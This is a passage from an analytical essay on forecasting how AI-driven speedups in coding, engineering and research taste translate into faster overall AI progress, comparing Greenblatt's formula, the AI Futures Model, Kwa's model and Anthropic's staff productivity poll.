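| 2 | 1.62 | 1.34 | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 2.64 | 1.79 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 60 | 17.6 | 5.58 | 3.98 | 3.52 |

Together, the first two steps give engineering speed an exponent of 0.42, so each doubling of engineering speed multiplies the pace of software progress by 1.34. If the exponents on all inputs add up to one, the rest of the labour has an exponent of 0.18 and experiment compute has an exponent of 0.40.

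Greenblatt chose an exponent of 0.7 because he thinks engineering makes up most of the labour in AI research, and because good engineering also produces better research tools. Kwa uses 0.5 for the same step, but applies it to time spent coding, which is narrower than engineering. This difference matters when putting a measured figure into the formula. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code is not an eightfold engineering speedup in Greenblatt's sense, because design and meetings did not become eight times as fast. Raising 8 to the power 0.7 would give a labour speedup of 4.3, whereas Kwa gets 2.8 with an exponent of 0.5.

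The exponent of 0.6 reflects Greenblatt's view that faster labour matters somewhat more than extra compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess about working with a tenth of the chips implied the same exponent. Greenblatt also points to their list of ways good engineers can make experiments use less compute and yield more information.

### Why he calls the constants charitable

Greenblatt deliberately picked generous values, because if even these gave only a modest speedup, the argument he was answering would fail. He checked them against AI 2027's estimate that the superhuman coder would speed up AI progress fivefold. He treated the coder's speed and number of copies as a 60-fold engineering speedup and got 5.5 after rounding. The match depends on the 60-fold figure, because AI 2027's own figure for coding was 100, which gives 6.9 in the formula.

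He also thought 5.5 was too high. He expected the superhuman coder's engineering alone to give a multiplier of about 3.5, and the total to be nearer 5 because such an AI would also speed up other research work a little.

His central estimate was that a twofold engineering speedup would make AI progress 1.15 times as fast, compared with 1.22 from the charitable constants. He did not list the less charitable constants behind this estimate, but they can be worked out roughly. With w at 0.55, an overall speedup of 1.15 requires a progress multiplier of 1.27, and so a combined exponent of about 0.35 instead of 0.42. In November, Redwood Research said that engineers who are effectively ten times as fast might make AI progress only around 70% faster, which implies an exponent of about 0.36. His figure of 3.5 for the superhuman coder implies an exponent of 0.31, which suggests that he expected the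 gains to flatten at high speeds.

### How fast engineering must get to double AI progress

The formula can also be solved for the engineering speedup that would double the overall pace. If w is 0.65, the progress multiplier has to reach 2.54, which requires engineering to become 9 times as fast. The required speedup is 12 times if w is 0.55 and 14 times if w is 0.5. Greenblatt's central estimates imply a combined exponent of 0.35, which raises the required speedup at w = 0.55 from 12 times to 19 times.

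These requirements are far more sensitive to the constants than the forward results are, because a small change in the exponent greatly changes the required speed. Someone who accepts the general form of the argument could reasonably think that a sevenfold speedup would be enough, or that it would take a thirtyfold one. But it is hard to get the requirement down to twofold or threefold. Making an engineering team three times as fast would transform its work but speed up AI progress as a whole by perhaps a third.

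Greenblatt therefore expected a period of roughly one and a half to four years in which AI greatly speeds up engineering at AI companies but does not yet fully automate it. He predicted that some people would wrongly claim during this period that AI had automated AI research without an explosion in capabilities, and that the worry about such an explosion had been mistaken. Others, especially inside the companies, would keep wrongly announcing that full automation was months away.

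### Filling in the years before full automation

Greenblatt also estimated the speedup by drawing a curve between the present and the superhuman coder. For the present he took an engineering speedup of 1.2, which he considered charitable, since he saw some chance that AI was slowing engineers down. The formula turns 1.2 into an overall speedup of 1.05. At the other end he took AI 2027's multiplier of 5, which becomes 3.6 overall at w = 0.65. He assumed that the two points were five years of progress apart at the 2025 pace, and joined them with the same kind of exponential curve that Lifland and Jurkovic used:

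overall speedup = 1 + 0.05 × (2.6/0.05)^(Y/5)

Y is the amount of progress since September 2025, measured in years at 2025's pace. The curve gives an overall speedup of 1.14 at Y = 1.3 and 1.24 at Y = 2. Greenblatt thought AI might be able to complete eight-hour tasks at roughly Y = 1.3.

Because progress speeds up along the way, two calendar years bring more than two years of progress. Greenblatt accounted for this with a differential equation in which Y grows at the rate the curve gives. The speedup then reaches 1.15 after 1.3 calendar years and 1.30 after two years, and it passes 2 after about three years. The superhuman coder arrives after about three and a half years instead of five. Starting from an overall speedup of 1.2 instead of 1.05, or ending at 8 instead of 3.6, brings that date forward by only about half a year.

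The curve and the formula agree well on the near future, but this is weak evidence for either. Greenblatt notes in a footnote that AI 2027 reached its figure of 5 by an estimation strategy similar to his own. The curve's starting value also comes from the formula, and he had used the same 5 to check the formula's constants.

The near-term values on the curve depend little on the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5. With a multiplier of 2.5, the overall speedup after 1.3 years is still 1.11. The assumed distance to the superhuman coder matters much more. If it were two and a half years of progress away instead of five, the same formula would give 1.39. The forecast's near-term speedups are therefore low mostly because of a judgement about how far AI still had to go, which his calculation does not separately support.

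### Where the formula stops working

Greenblatt defends the formula only for moderate speedups. Because a power law has no ceiling, these constants imply that engineering a million times as fast would make software progress 330 times as fast, even with the same scientists choosing experiments at the same speed. Greenblatt does not believe this. He writes that if AI accelerated only engineering, the company would at some point be waiting for its research scientists, and further gains would become very small.

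Greenblatt's results for large engineering speedups depend heavily on his first step. Suppose we replace that step with Amdahl's law, and engineering is 70% of research labour while the other 30% does not speed up. Labour can then never go more than 3.3 times as fast. With his other two steps unchanged and w at 0.65, a twofold engineering speedup gives an overall speedup of 1.19, compared with 1.22 in his version. A fourfold speedup gives 1.37 instead of 1.51, and a 60-fold speedup gives 1.66 instead of 3.98. The two versions nearly agree for a twofold engineering speedup, but the calculation that a ninefold one would double AI progress is much less secure, because under Amdahl's law faster engineering alone could never raise the overall speedup above 1.69.

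Assuming a hard ceiling is probably wrong too. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt imagines AI that does easily checked work a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people but is no better than current AI at anything else. He thinks AI research would still speed up massively, through methods quite unlike today's, such as running enormous numbers of very small experiments.

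The formula also treats all engineering as having one speed, which had become a poor description by spring 2026. Redwood Research reports trials in which an AI system, given an hour or two of written guidance, completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on large software projects. On an AI research task, improving something that people had already optimised well, the same setup made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. The system could easily test its software and keep fixing what failed, but on the research task it was poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue.

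Little of the work at AI companies is as easy to check as those software projects. Building internal tools and writing an efficient version of an experiment from an exact specification come close. Speeding up a full-scale training run is harder to check, because finding out whether a change is safe can take an expensive run. The average speedup across all this work can rise slowly even as some of it comes to take almost no effort.

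Greenblatt's calculation covers only AI labour that resembles what human staff do. AI might also improve AI in other ways, such as by producing huge numbers of training environments, the automatically scored practice tasks on which companies train their models. In 2025 he doubted that this would push progress far above trend. But he gave a 15% chance of a large speedup from AI that does eight-hour tasks, and about 7 of those 15 percentage points came from mechanisms of this kind, which the formula leaves out.

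At least part of this was happening by summer 2026. In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Ryan Greenblatt says that companies use huge amounts of AI labour to build training environments. He credits this labour and better knowledge of what to build for most of the improvement in environments since 2024. An engineering speedup already includes the AI's help where engineers would otherwise have built the environments themselves, but it excludes any benefit from having far more environments than any staff could write.

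### The forecast and what arrived in 2026

Greenblatt's forecast concerned AI that could complete, about half the time, fairly self-contained engineering tasks of up to eight hours inside an AI company. A task fell within that limit if at least one in five of the company's research engineers, picked at random and given no special preparation, would finish it in eight hours. He assumed that this would require a 16-hour time horizon on METR's tasks, meaning a 50% success rate on tasks that take people 16 hours. If horizons doubled every 170 days, AI would reach that level around the end of 2026. He expected such AI to make engineering about twice as fast once engineers had adapted to it. Because it might arrive late and adaptation takes time, his overall estimate for the end of 2026 was only 1.1.

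AI that could do eight-hour tasks in the 2025 sense had probably arrived, or nearly so, by the start of April 2026, about nine months ahead of the trend Greenblatt had extrapolated. METR's time horizons doubled about every three and a half months in 2025, according to Redwood Research. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's best internal model at that point matched the company's engineers on tasks of about five hours. That test is harder than the one in his forecast, because the engineers already knew the relevant code, the tasks were a random sample weighted by value instead of self-contained ones, and the AI had to produce the better result half the time.

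The speedups that came with it were close to what he had predicted for that level of capability. His estimates over the period were:

| Date | Engineering speedup | Labour speedup | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1.2, charitably | | 1.05 |
| Start of 2026 | 1.4 | | |
| Start of April 2026 | 1.6 | | 1.15 to 1.2 |
| April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview | 1.75 | 1.55 | |
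| Later in 2026 | | 1.7 | |

The 1.6 applies to OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2025 Greenblatt expected 1.75 at the end of 2026, so by his own estimates engineering reached that speed about eight months early. The April figure comes from his reply to Anthropic's productivity survey, in which Redwood Research describes it as a low-confidence guess. The last figure is a private estimate that the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has reported without giving his reasoning. With the 0.7 exponent, a labour speedup of 1.7 would correspond to engineering about 2.1 times as fast.

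His conversion from engineering speed to overall progress also became more generous. An engineering speedup of 1.6 gives an overall speedup of 1.14 with the constants he had called charitable, and about 1.10 with those behind his central estimate. By April 2026 he put the overall speedup at 1.15 to 1.2. One reason is a higher software share, which Redwood Research puts at perhaps 60% or 80%. The reply to the survey uses two thirds, with a slightly lower exponent of 0.55 on labour. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview he estimates that five years of AI progress without bigger training runs would take about eight years' worth of algorithmic progress, which implies a share of about 63%. His April figures of 1.75 for engineering and 1.55 for labour also imply an exponent of 0.78 in the first step, above the charitable 0.7. He may have been counting AI's help with work other than engineering, but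 these guesses are so rough that the difference could easily be noise.

None of this confirms the exponents. Greenblatt calculated the overall figure of 1.15 to 1.2 from the engineering speedup, rather than by measuring how fast AI improved. He applied the same three discounts as in 2025, for other labour, compute and growing training runs.

His estimate of the input is just as open to dispute. From Anthropic's code output, Kwa infers that coding agents alone made its researchers about 2.5 times as fast by mid-2026. The figure falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 if AI-written code is nearly twice as long as human code for the same job and AI speeds up important code less than routine code. Kwa's simplest estimate is 2.8, which becomes a progress multiplier of 1.77 with Greenblatt's newer labour exponent of 0.55. Greenblatt's own estimate of 1.7 becomes 1.34. Raising the exponent to 0.6 would change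 either result by 5% or less, so in 2026 the disagreement about how much faster people were working mattered far more than the choice between those exponents.

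## The AI Futures Model: coding, experiment compute and research taste combined

AI 2027 guessed a multiplier for each milestone and used a curve to fill in the years between. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the guesses with equations that calculate the speed of software progress at every moment from how much coding AI can do, how much experiment compute the company has and how good its research taste is. Anyone can therefore enter a coding speedup and see how it changes research speed. The forecasters say they took some parameters from data and chose the rest by intuition.

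### From coding tasks to experiments

The model divides coding into a large number of tasks. The labour on each task is the human work plus the work of AI agents, which contribute nothing to a task until they are capable enough to do it. The company spreads its people and agents over the tasks as efficiently as it can, and a CES function with a rho of −2 combines the results:

coding labour = (average of G^(−2) over all tasks)^(−1/2)

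Here G is the labour on one task, relative to what the human team alone would put into it. Because rho is negative, a few neglected tasks hold back the total. Suppose agents can do a share f of the tasks and supply so much labour that nobody ever waits for those tasks. All the human coders then move to the remaining tasks, and the formula simplifies to

coding speedup = 1/(1 − f)^1.5

Coding is 2.8 times as fast if agents can do half of the tasks, 4 times as fast at 60%, and 32 times as fast at 90%. If tasks could not substitute for each other at all, the speedups would be 2, 2.5 and 10.

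These are parallel speedups. The model takes roughly the square root to convert them to serial speedups, so having four times as many coders has the same effect as having the original coders work twice as fast.

Serial coding labour (L) and experiment compute (C) then combine into experiment throughput, the rate at which the company gets experiments done:

throughput = (a × C^(0.65 × rho) + (1 − a) × L^rho)^(1/rho)

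L and C are multiples of their starting amounts, and a is the weight on compute. The median rho is −0.155, which is close enough to 0 that the formula behaves much like Cobb-Douglas for moderate changes. Because rho is negative, though, the gain from faster coding still has an upper limit when the number of chips is fixed.

The exponent of 0.65 on compute is a penalty for working in parallel. Twice as many chips let a company run more experiments at once, but the results don't arrive any sooner to guide the next round. A company with twice the serial labour and twice the chips therefore gets only 1.7 to 1.8 times the throughput. This is consistent with Redwood Research's rule that twice as much of everything should double the speed of research, because the rule describes a company running at double speed, which would need faster chips and not just more of them.

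A parallel coding speedup of 4 becomes a serial speedup of 2. With equal weights and no extra compute, throughput rises to

(0.5 + 0.5 × 2^(−0.155))^(−1/0.155) = 1.40

Equal weights are only an illustration. The forecasters' estimate of how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour is a better guide to the weight on compute, a. Their 90% interval runs from 2 to 201 times the normal speed, with a geometric midpoint of 20. As L grows without limit, throughput approaches a^(1/rho), so a ceiling of 20 requires an a of 0.63. With that weight, the same coding speedup raises throughput to 1.28. The weight also implies that a company with a tenth of its compute would work at 0.38 times its normal speed, close to the 0.4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed for AI 2027.

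| Parallel coding speedup | Serial coding speedup | Throughput, equal weights | Throughput, compute weight 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.40 | 1.28 |
| 32 | 5.7 | 2.24 | 1.81 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 87 | 20 |

At the AI Futures Model's automated coder milestone, a company would rather lose all its human coders than stop using AI for coding. The model's median parallel speedup at this milestone is 32. Faster coding alone would then make experiments go about twice as fast.

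AI 2027 put the superhuman coder's coding speedup at 100. If that is a serial figure, the new formula converts it to a research speedup of between 3.9 and 6.7, a range that includes the 5 Kokotajlo and Lifland chose. The new model therefore predicts about the same effect from extremely fast coding as AI 2027 did.

It is also close to Greenblatt's formula, in which doubling engineering speed makes software progress 1.34 times as fast. The new model gives 1.28 to 1.40 for a serial coding speedup of 2, but only 1.13 to 1.19 for a parallel speedup of 2. At this level, whether the speedup is serial or parallel matters more than which of the two formulas is used.

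### Research taste, and ideas that get harder to find

Faster coding gets more experiments done, and research taste determines how much each experiment is worth. The model multiplies the two:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

The median researcher at the company has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. AI's taste improves with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. AI replaces any researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average after these replacements. AI therefore adds little at first, when it can replace only the weakest researchers. An average probably understates what the best researchers contribute, since they set directions for everyone else.

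Kokotajlo used his own parameters to check how coding and research taste progress together in the model. When the serial coding speedup reaches about 10, AI has the research taste of a median researcher at an AI company, which sounded right to him. A serial speedup of 10 is a parallel speedup of about 100, well beyond the automated coder milestone. Most of the research speedup before that point has to come from coding.

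Research effort determines how fast software efficiency (S) improves:

dS/dt = S^(1 − beta) × research effort

Dividing both sides by S shows that the growth rate is research effort divided by S^beta. As software gets better, the same effort produces a smaller percentage improvement, because the easier ideas have already been found. The higher beta is, the faster ideas get harder to find.

For this reason, a lasting multiplier of 2 doubles the growth rate only at first. Suppose a company's research effort doubles every two years, just enough to keep its software improving at a steady rate. AI then doubles its research effort once, on top of the usual growth. Software progress immediately goes twice as fast, but it also uses up ideas twice as fast. The growth rate is a third above normal after two years and a seventh above normal after four. In the long run, the company's software stays two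 years ahead of where it would have been but improves no faster than before. These figures are the same for any positive beta. To keep progress at double speed, the company would need a multiplier that kept rising.

### What changed from AI 2027

The timelines model in AI 2027 left out this effect. It assumed that a twofold speedup would double the growth rate for as long as the speedup lasted. The forecasters say they had not noticed they were making this assumption.

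Correcting it was one of several changes that made their forecast for the superhuman coder much later. The AI Futures Project compared the old and new models using Lifland's median parameters. The old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031. The forecasters divide the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay to the superhuman coder |
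|---|---|
| Weaker effect of AI help before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Experiment compute included as an input | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the trend in time horizons | 1 year |

The first row includes both lower multipliers for the intermediate years and the correction for harder ideas. In the old model, an AI halfway to the superhuman coder had half of the final speedup on a logarithmic scale. With Lifland's estimates for the two ends, the multiplier at the halfway point was 3.1 instead of the intended 1.87. This programming error accounts for about half of the drop in the intermediate multipliers between the two models. The other half arises because even the intended curve gave higher multipliers than the new equations do.

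The second row shows the slowdown from treating chips as scarce. The old timelines model counted only labour as an input to software progress, even though the part of AI 2027 that estimated the superhuman coder's multiplier discussed experiment compute at length.

Improvements to the model changed the forecast more than new evidence did. The main date forecast by the old model depended heavily on how much AI of intermediate skill would speed up research, a quantity nobody had measured.

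New evidence then partly reversed the earlier shift in the forecast. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They did so mainly because METR's time horizons were doubling about every four months, rather than the five and a half they had assumed. The equations linking coding to research speed had not changed.

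### A simpler model

The model still relied on time horizons to decide how capable an automated coder has to be, and Kwa thought that this made it fragile. One uncertain parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is harder or easier than the last, and changing it could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he built an alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33. It has one main equation:

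dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^alpha × C^zeta × S^(1 − beta)

Here L is human labour and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Since people work only on the other tasks, effective labour is L/(1 − f). Kwa assumes that one task cannot substitute for another, and he treats coding and research taste as one kind of work. He combines labour and compute in a Cobb-Douglas function, the only one of his simplifications that makes progress faster than in the original model.

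Kwa put f at 25% to 50% in January 2026, which is a parallel labour speedup of 1.33 to 2. The middle of his ranges gives labour an exponent of about 0.21. A speedup of 2 then makes software progress 1.16 times as fast, and automating 99% of the tasks, a speedup of 100, makes it 2.6 times as fast. In the AI Futures Model, a parallel coding speedup of 2 multiplies throughput by 1.13 to 1.19, and a speedup of 100 multiplies it by 2.1 to 2.9. The two models agree closely, but Kwa took some of his parameters from other forecasts, so his figures are not independent evidence.

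In Kwa's model, f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, without reaching 100%. His median date for 99% automation is 2032. A hand calculation that leaves out any speedup from AI gives a similar date. If software efficiency grows fivefold each year and compute 2.6-fold, as he assumes for 2026, effective compute grows 13-fold each year. With the middle values of his other ranges, going from 37% to 99% automation requires about a two-millionfold increase in effective compute. At 13-fold a year, that takes a little under six years, until late 2031. In the full simulation, the speedup from automation seems only to offset ideas getting harder to find and compute growing more slowly.

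Kwa also found that the relative weights of labour and compute have little effect on when AI automates most of the work, because both inputs grow quickly. So in this model at least, people can disagree a lot about how labour converts into research speed and still expect similar dates. The conversion would matter more if compute stopped growing.

### Extrapolating the coding speedup

Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he would rather extrapolate the coding speedup than the time horizon, if only there were good data on it. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had added this as a second way of dating the automated coder, with AI company revenue as a third. In the simplest version, the gain from AI, which is the coding speedup minus 1, grows exponentially. The time until the automated coder is then

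doubling time × log2((speedup at the automated coder − 1)/(speedup now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speedup of 2 now, a gain that doubles every 5 months, and a speedup of 20 at the automated coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the automated coder around May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows how much depends on each:

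| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings needed | Months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 |
| Speedup is already 4 | 2.7 | 13 |
| Speedup is only 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 |
| Automated coder requires 32 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 |

The 1.04 figure is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound. It comes from a METR study that found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. That survey and an earlier one suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after correcting for how far the newest model was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend.

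Kokotajlo expects employees to overestimate their gains, but points out that a steady bias would not affect the doubling time, which is correct if they always exaggerate by the same factor. However, the first survey figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey, so the bias may well have changed. He settled on 5 months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought progress was slower.

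In the model, AI reaches the automated coder milestone when it would get as much coding done without people as people would without AI. This corresponds to a speedup of 20 or more, rather than just a doubling, because AI and people are good at different tasks. Suppose agents do 90% of coding tasks almost instantly, but are so slow at the other 10% that overall they only match the human team. If the human coders all work on that 10%, the formula for coding labour gives a combined speedup of about 33. Without the human coders, nearly all of that gain would be lost.

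Kokotajlo uses 20 instead of the full model's 32 because the model doesn't account for companies using AI on coding tasks that AI does less efficiently than people.

The equations treat all of these figures as parallel speedups. The AI Futures Project's April update called the input "current parallel coding uplift", and the August version applies it to coding labour before taking the square root. Kokotajlo's speedup of 2 is therefore a serial speedup of 1.4, which raises experiment throughput by 13 to 19%. His speedup of 20 is a serial speedup of 4.5, which multiplies throughput by 1.7 to 2.

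But it is unclear whether the evidence for the 2 measures a parallel speedup. METR's study compared how long tasks took with and without AI, which is closer to a serial measure. Kokotajlo also cites Greenblatt's private estimate that all research labour goes 1.7 times as fast. If that estimate is serial, like the inputs to Greenblatt's formula, it corresponds to a parallel speedup of 2.9. If the coding speedup of 2 is also serial, the parallel speedup is already 4, and the wait for the automated coder falls from 21 months to 13 at the same doubling time.

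Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the simple extrapolation's result before he set his inputs for the coding speedup.

### Other changes in August 2026

A better training method improves an AI system only once the company trains a model with it. Earlier versions of the AI Futures Model ignored this delay, but the AI Futures Project now simulates the leading company's training runs. This change makes very fast progress less likely. It matters most after the automated coder, when software could otherwise improve several times over in the months that a training run takes.

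The forecasters also stopped treating the current pace of progress as the pace people would achieve without AI. That shortcut was reasonable when AI helped very little, but as AI helped more, the shortcut understated how much effective compute had gone into recent gains and so made the automated coder look closer than it was.

A separate comparison measures how fast events are moving relative to the AI 2027 scenario. The estimate was about 65% of the scenario's pace in April and 70 to 90% in August, depending on which measures the forecasters used and how they combined them. In the scenario, the automated coder arrives about 1.75 years after April 2025. At 75% of that pace, it would take 2.33 years and arrive in mid-2027.

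That is almost a year earlier than Kokotajlo's extrapolation, and there is good reason to trust it less. The speedup of AI research was far behind the other measures, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting value in the scenario. Stretching the scenario's calendar by a constant factor keeps its acceleration in the later months, but that acceleration depends on the multipliers that the new model had reduced.

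### A measurement of research taste

By the time the August version came out, three forecasters had seen early results from an unpublished test of AI's research taste. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI gains taste from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and his estimate of the best researchers' taste from 3.7 to 4 times the median. The results also influenced Brendan Halstead's first published estimates. Kokotajlo already assumed faster progress than either of them and did not change his estimates.

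The test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), appeared in October. It gave AI systems eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing data for training a small language model. Each system proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent wrote and ran the experiments. Every system used the same coding agent, so differences in coding skill didn't affect the comparison. Twenty-four human experts worked with that agent under the same limit of 40 hours on one chip, and the best human attempt at each task became the standard. A system that matched the expert's final score in 20 hours instead of 40 would have a compute multiplier of 2.

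Claude Opus 5.5, the best system, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier among leading systems had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures Model. They measured progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Under Kokotajlo's parameters, research taste doubles about every 8 points. On the test, it had recently doubled every 4.6 points, or roughly every four months if the index rises by 15 points a year.

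The faster rate matters because of a feedback loop that the forecasters call a taste-only singularity. Better taste improves software, which in turn improves taste, and each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without more chips or coding. The loop accelerates in this way when taste doubles more than beta times for each doubling of effective compute. Lifland's medians in December 2025 were 0.248 doublings and a beta of 0.315, so each doubling of speed would have taken about 20% longer than the one before. With Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026, the loop accelerates in 51% of simulations, and the new rate raises that to 88%. It also moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

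Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations. Their test doesn't measure skill at choosing which problems to work on, and the calculation assumes that this skill improves as quickly as the skills the test does measure. In real research, the scoring method is often hidden. When they hid it on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two systems they tried fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a new kind of method.

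The acceleration also depends on the choice of measure. Final scores, regardless of the compute used, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear change in December 2025. The measures probably differ because scores improve slowly towards the end of a run, so a system only slightly better than the expert can reach the expert's final score many hours earlier. This saves compute on these tasks, but it does not mean that the systems found much better solutions.

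In the AI Futures Model, the coding speedup from an automated coder roughly doubles research speed. Research taste 2.3 times as good would speed up research at least as much, if the improvement applied to all of a company's research and not only to tasks on a single chip.

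## Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure and what it implies for research speed

When Kokotajlo estimated the current coding speedup at 2, Anthropic staff had already reported a figure of 4. In March 2026 the company polled 130 employees on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it later offered only to a limited set of partners. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with the model as with no AI. If everything researchers do went four times as fast, software progress would be about twice as fast, according to Greenblatt's formula. Whether that result applies depends on whether the employees meant that all their work went four times as fast, and whether they were right.

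### What each figure measures

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, first gave the figure as a geometric mean of about 4. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* added the median and the wording. Respondents compared their output with what they would have produced without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases. Respondents had also had access to the model for at most five weeks, because internal use began on 24 February.

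Staff reported smaller gains from the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. In that model's system card, Anthropic describes a survey of 16 technical staff who estimated productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%, or a doubling. Anthropic deliberately included people in maintenance and infrastructure roles instead of asking only heavy users. The rise from twofold to fourfold productivity therefore reflects a different group of people and a different question as well as a better model.

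Anthropic has also published figures on code, which measure other things:

| Figure | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 survey | 1.3 to 8 times, median 2 | Staff's own estimates of their productivity |
| Mythos Preview poll | About 4 times | Staff's own estimates of their output, compared with no AI |
| Merged code written by Claude, May 2026 | Over 80% | A fraction of the code, not a speedup |
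| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | The quantity of code, not its value |
| Training-code task | About 3 times in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 | How much faster a program runs after Claude has rewritten it |

Claude's share of merged code, which is code that has entered the company's shared codebase, was in the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, reported by Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, is also a share of work.

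The 52 is the easiest figure to misread. It comes from a test in which Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. The result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. Engineers have already optimised the code used in real training runs, so there is less left to gain. The task does show that Claude has become far better at optimising code when the goal is fixed and the result is easy to measure.

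### How Anthropic converts the fourfold figure

Anthropic estimates that the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported speeds up overall progress by a factor of less than 2. It combined the reported figure with its best estimate of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. It also estimates that doubling the rate of progress through higher productivity alone would require a gain roughly ten times as large as the one reported.

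The company does not give its formula, but these two statements limit what it can be. Suppose 40-fold productivity doubles the speed of progress. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, that power is 0.19, and fourfold productivity makes progress 1.3 times as fast. If progress follows Amdahl's law instead, about half of the work speeds up, and fourfold productivity makes progress 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic's estimate of the speedup from Mythos Preview is therefore probably between 1.3 and 1.6 times.

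It applies the discount mainly because researchers need compute to test promising ideas at scale before relying on them. It also expects diminishing returns to research effort over time, and says that doubling headcount or output per hour would fall far short of doubling the rate of progress. Diminishing returns could explain much of the factor of 40 if Anthropic means a lasting doubling, because sustaining one in the AI Futures Model requires a multiplier that keeps rising.

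Anthropic also checked some early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than people first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, it became unclear who deserved credit once Anthropic reconstructed the full sequence of events. Anthropic followed up only on positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody noticed at first.

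A separate survey of 18 staff is consistent with this. Only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and respondents said its weaknesses included taste, verification and managing ambiguous, week-long tasks. If AI speeds up execution much more than these skills, a researcher may honestly report producing four times as much while choosing directions no faster than before.

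### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt replied in April 2026, in the Redwood Research post that separates serial from parallel speedups. He first took the figure literally, as a serial speedup of everything that technical staff do, including meetings and thinking. His formula at the time was

progress multiplier = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

With no extra compute, a fourfold labour speedup makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times faster. If algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress, the estimated overall speedup is about 1.75.

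If he came to believe in a true fourfold speedup, his median estimate for the automated coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years, and his median for AI that matches human researchers across AI R&D would move from five years to about 2.5. Most of this change would come from learning that AI was much closer to those milestones than he had thought, because so large a speedup would require very capable AI. The faster pace itself would account for little of the change.

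He thinks the figure is very unlikely to be right in this sense. His own guess is 1.55, which converts to an overall speedup of 1.18 by the same formula. He gives little public evidence for this guess, but his impression is that well-informed Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in some detail would say something closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Greenblatt was also sceptical that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a labour speedup of 40, as Anthropic's calculation assumes. His formula gives 5.3, and he understands that the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8. If Anthropic really thinks the figure is 40, he argues, it has its own model of AI progress that leads to much less concern than the public ones, and it should publish that model or let outsiders review it.

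The disagreement is very sensitive to the exponent on labour. Greenblatt finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too, and they give quite different results:

| Exponent on labour | Overall speedup from 4 times the labour | Labour speedup needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.09 | 3.7 |

If he used 0.3, he would nearly agree with Anthropic about the effect of a fourfold speedup. Someone who thinks experiment compute limits research much more than he thinks it does could therefore accept the poll and still expect only modest acceleration.

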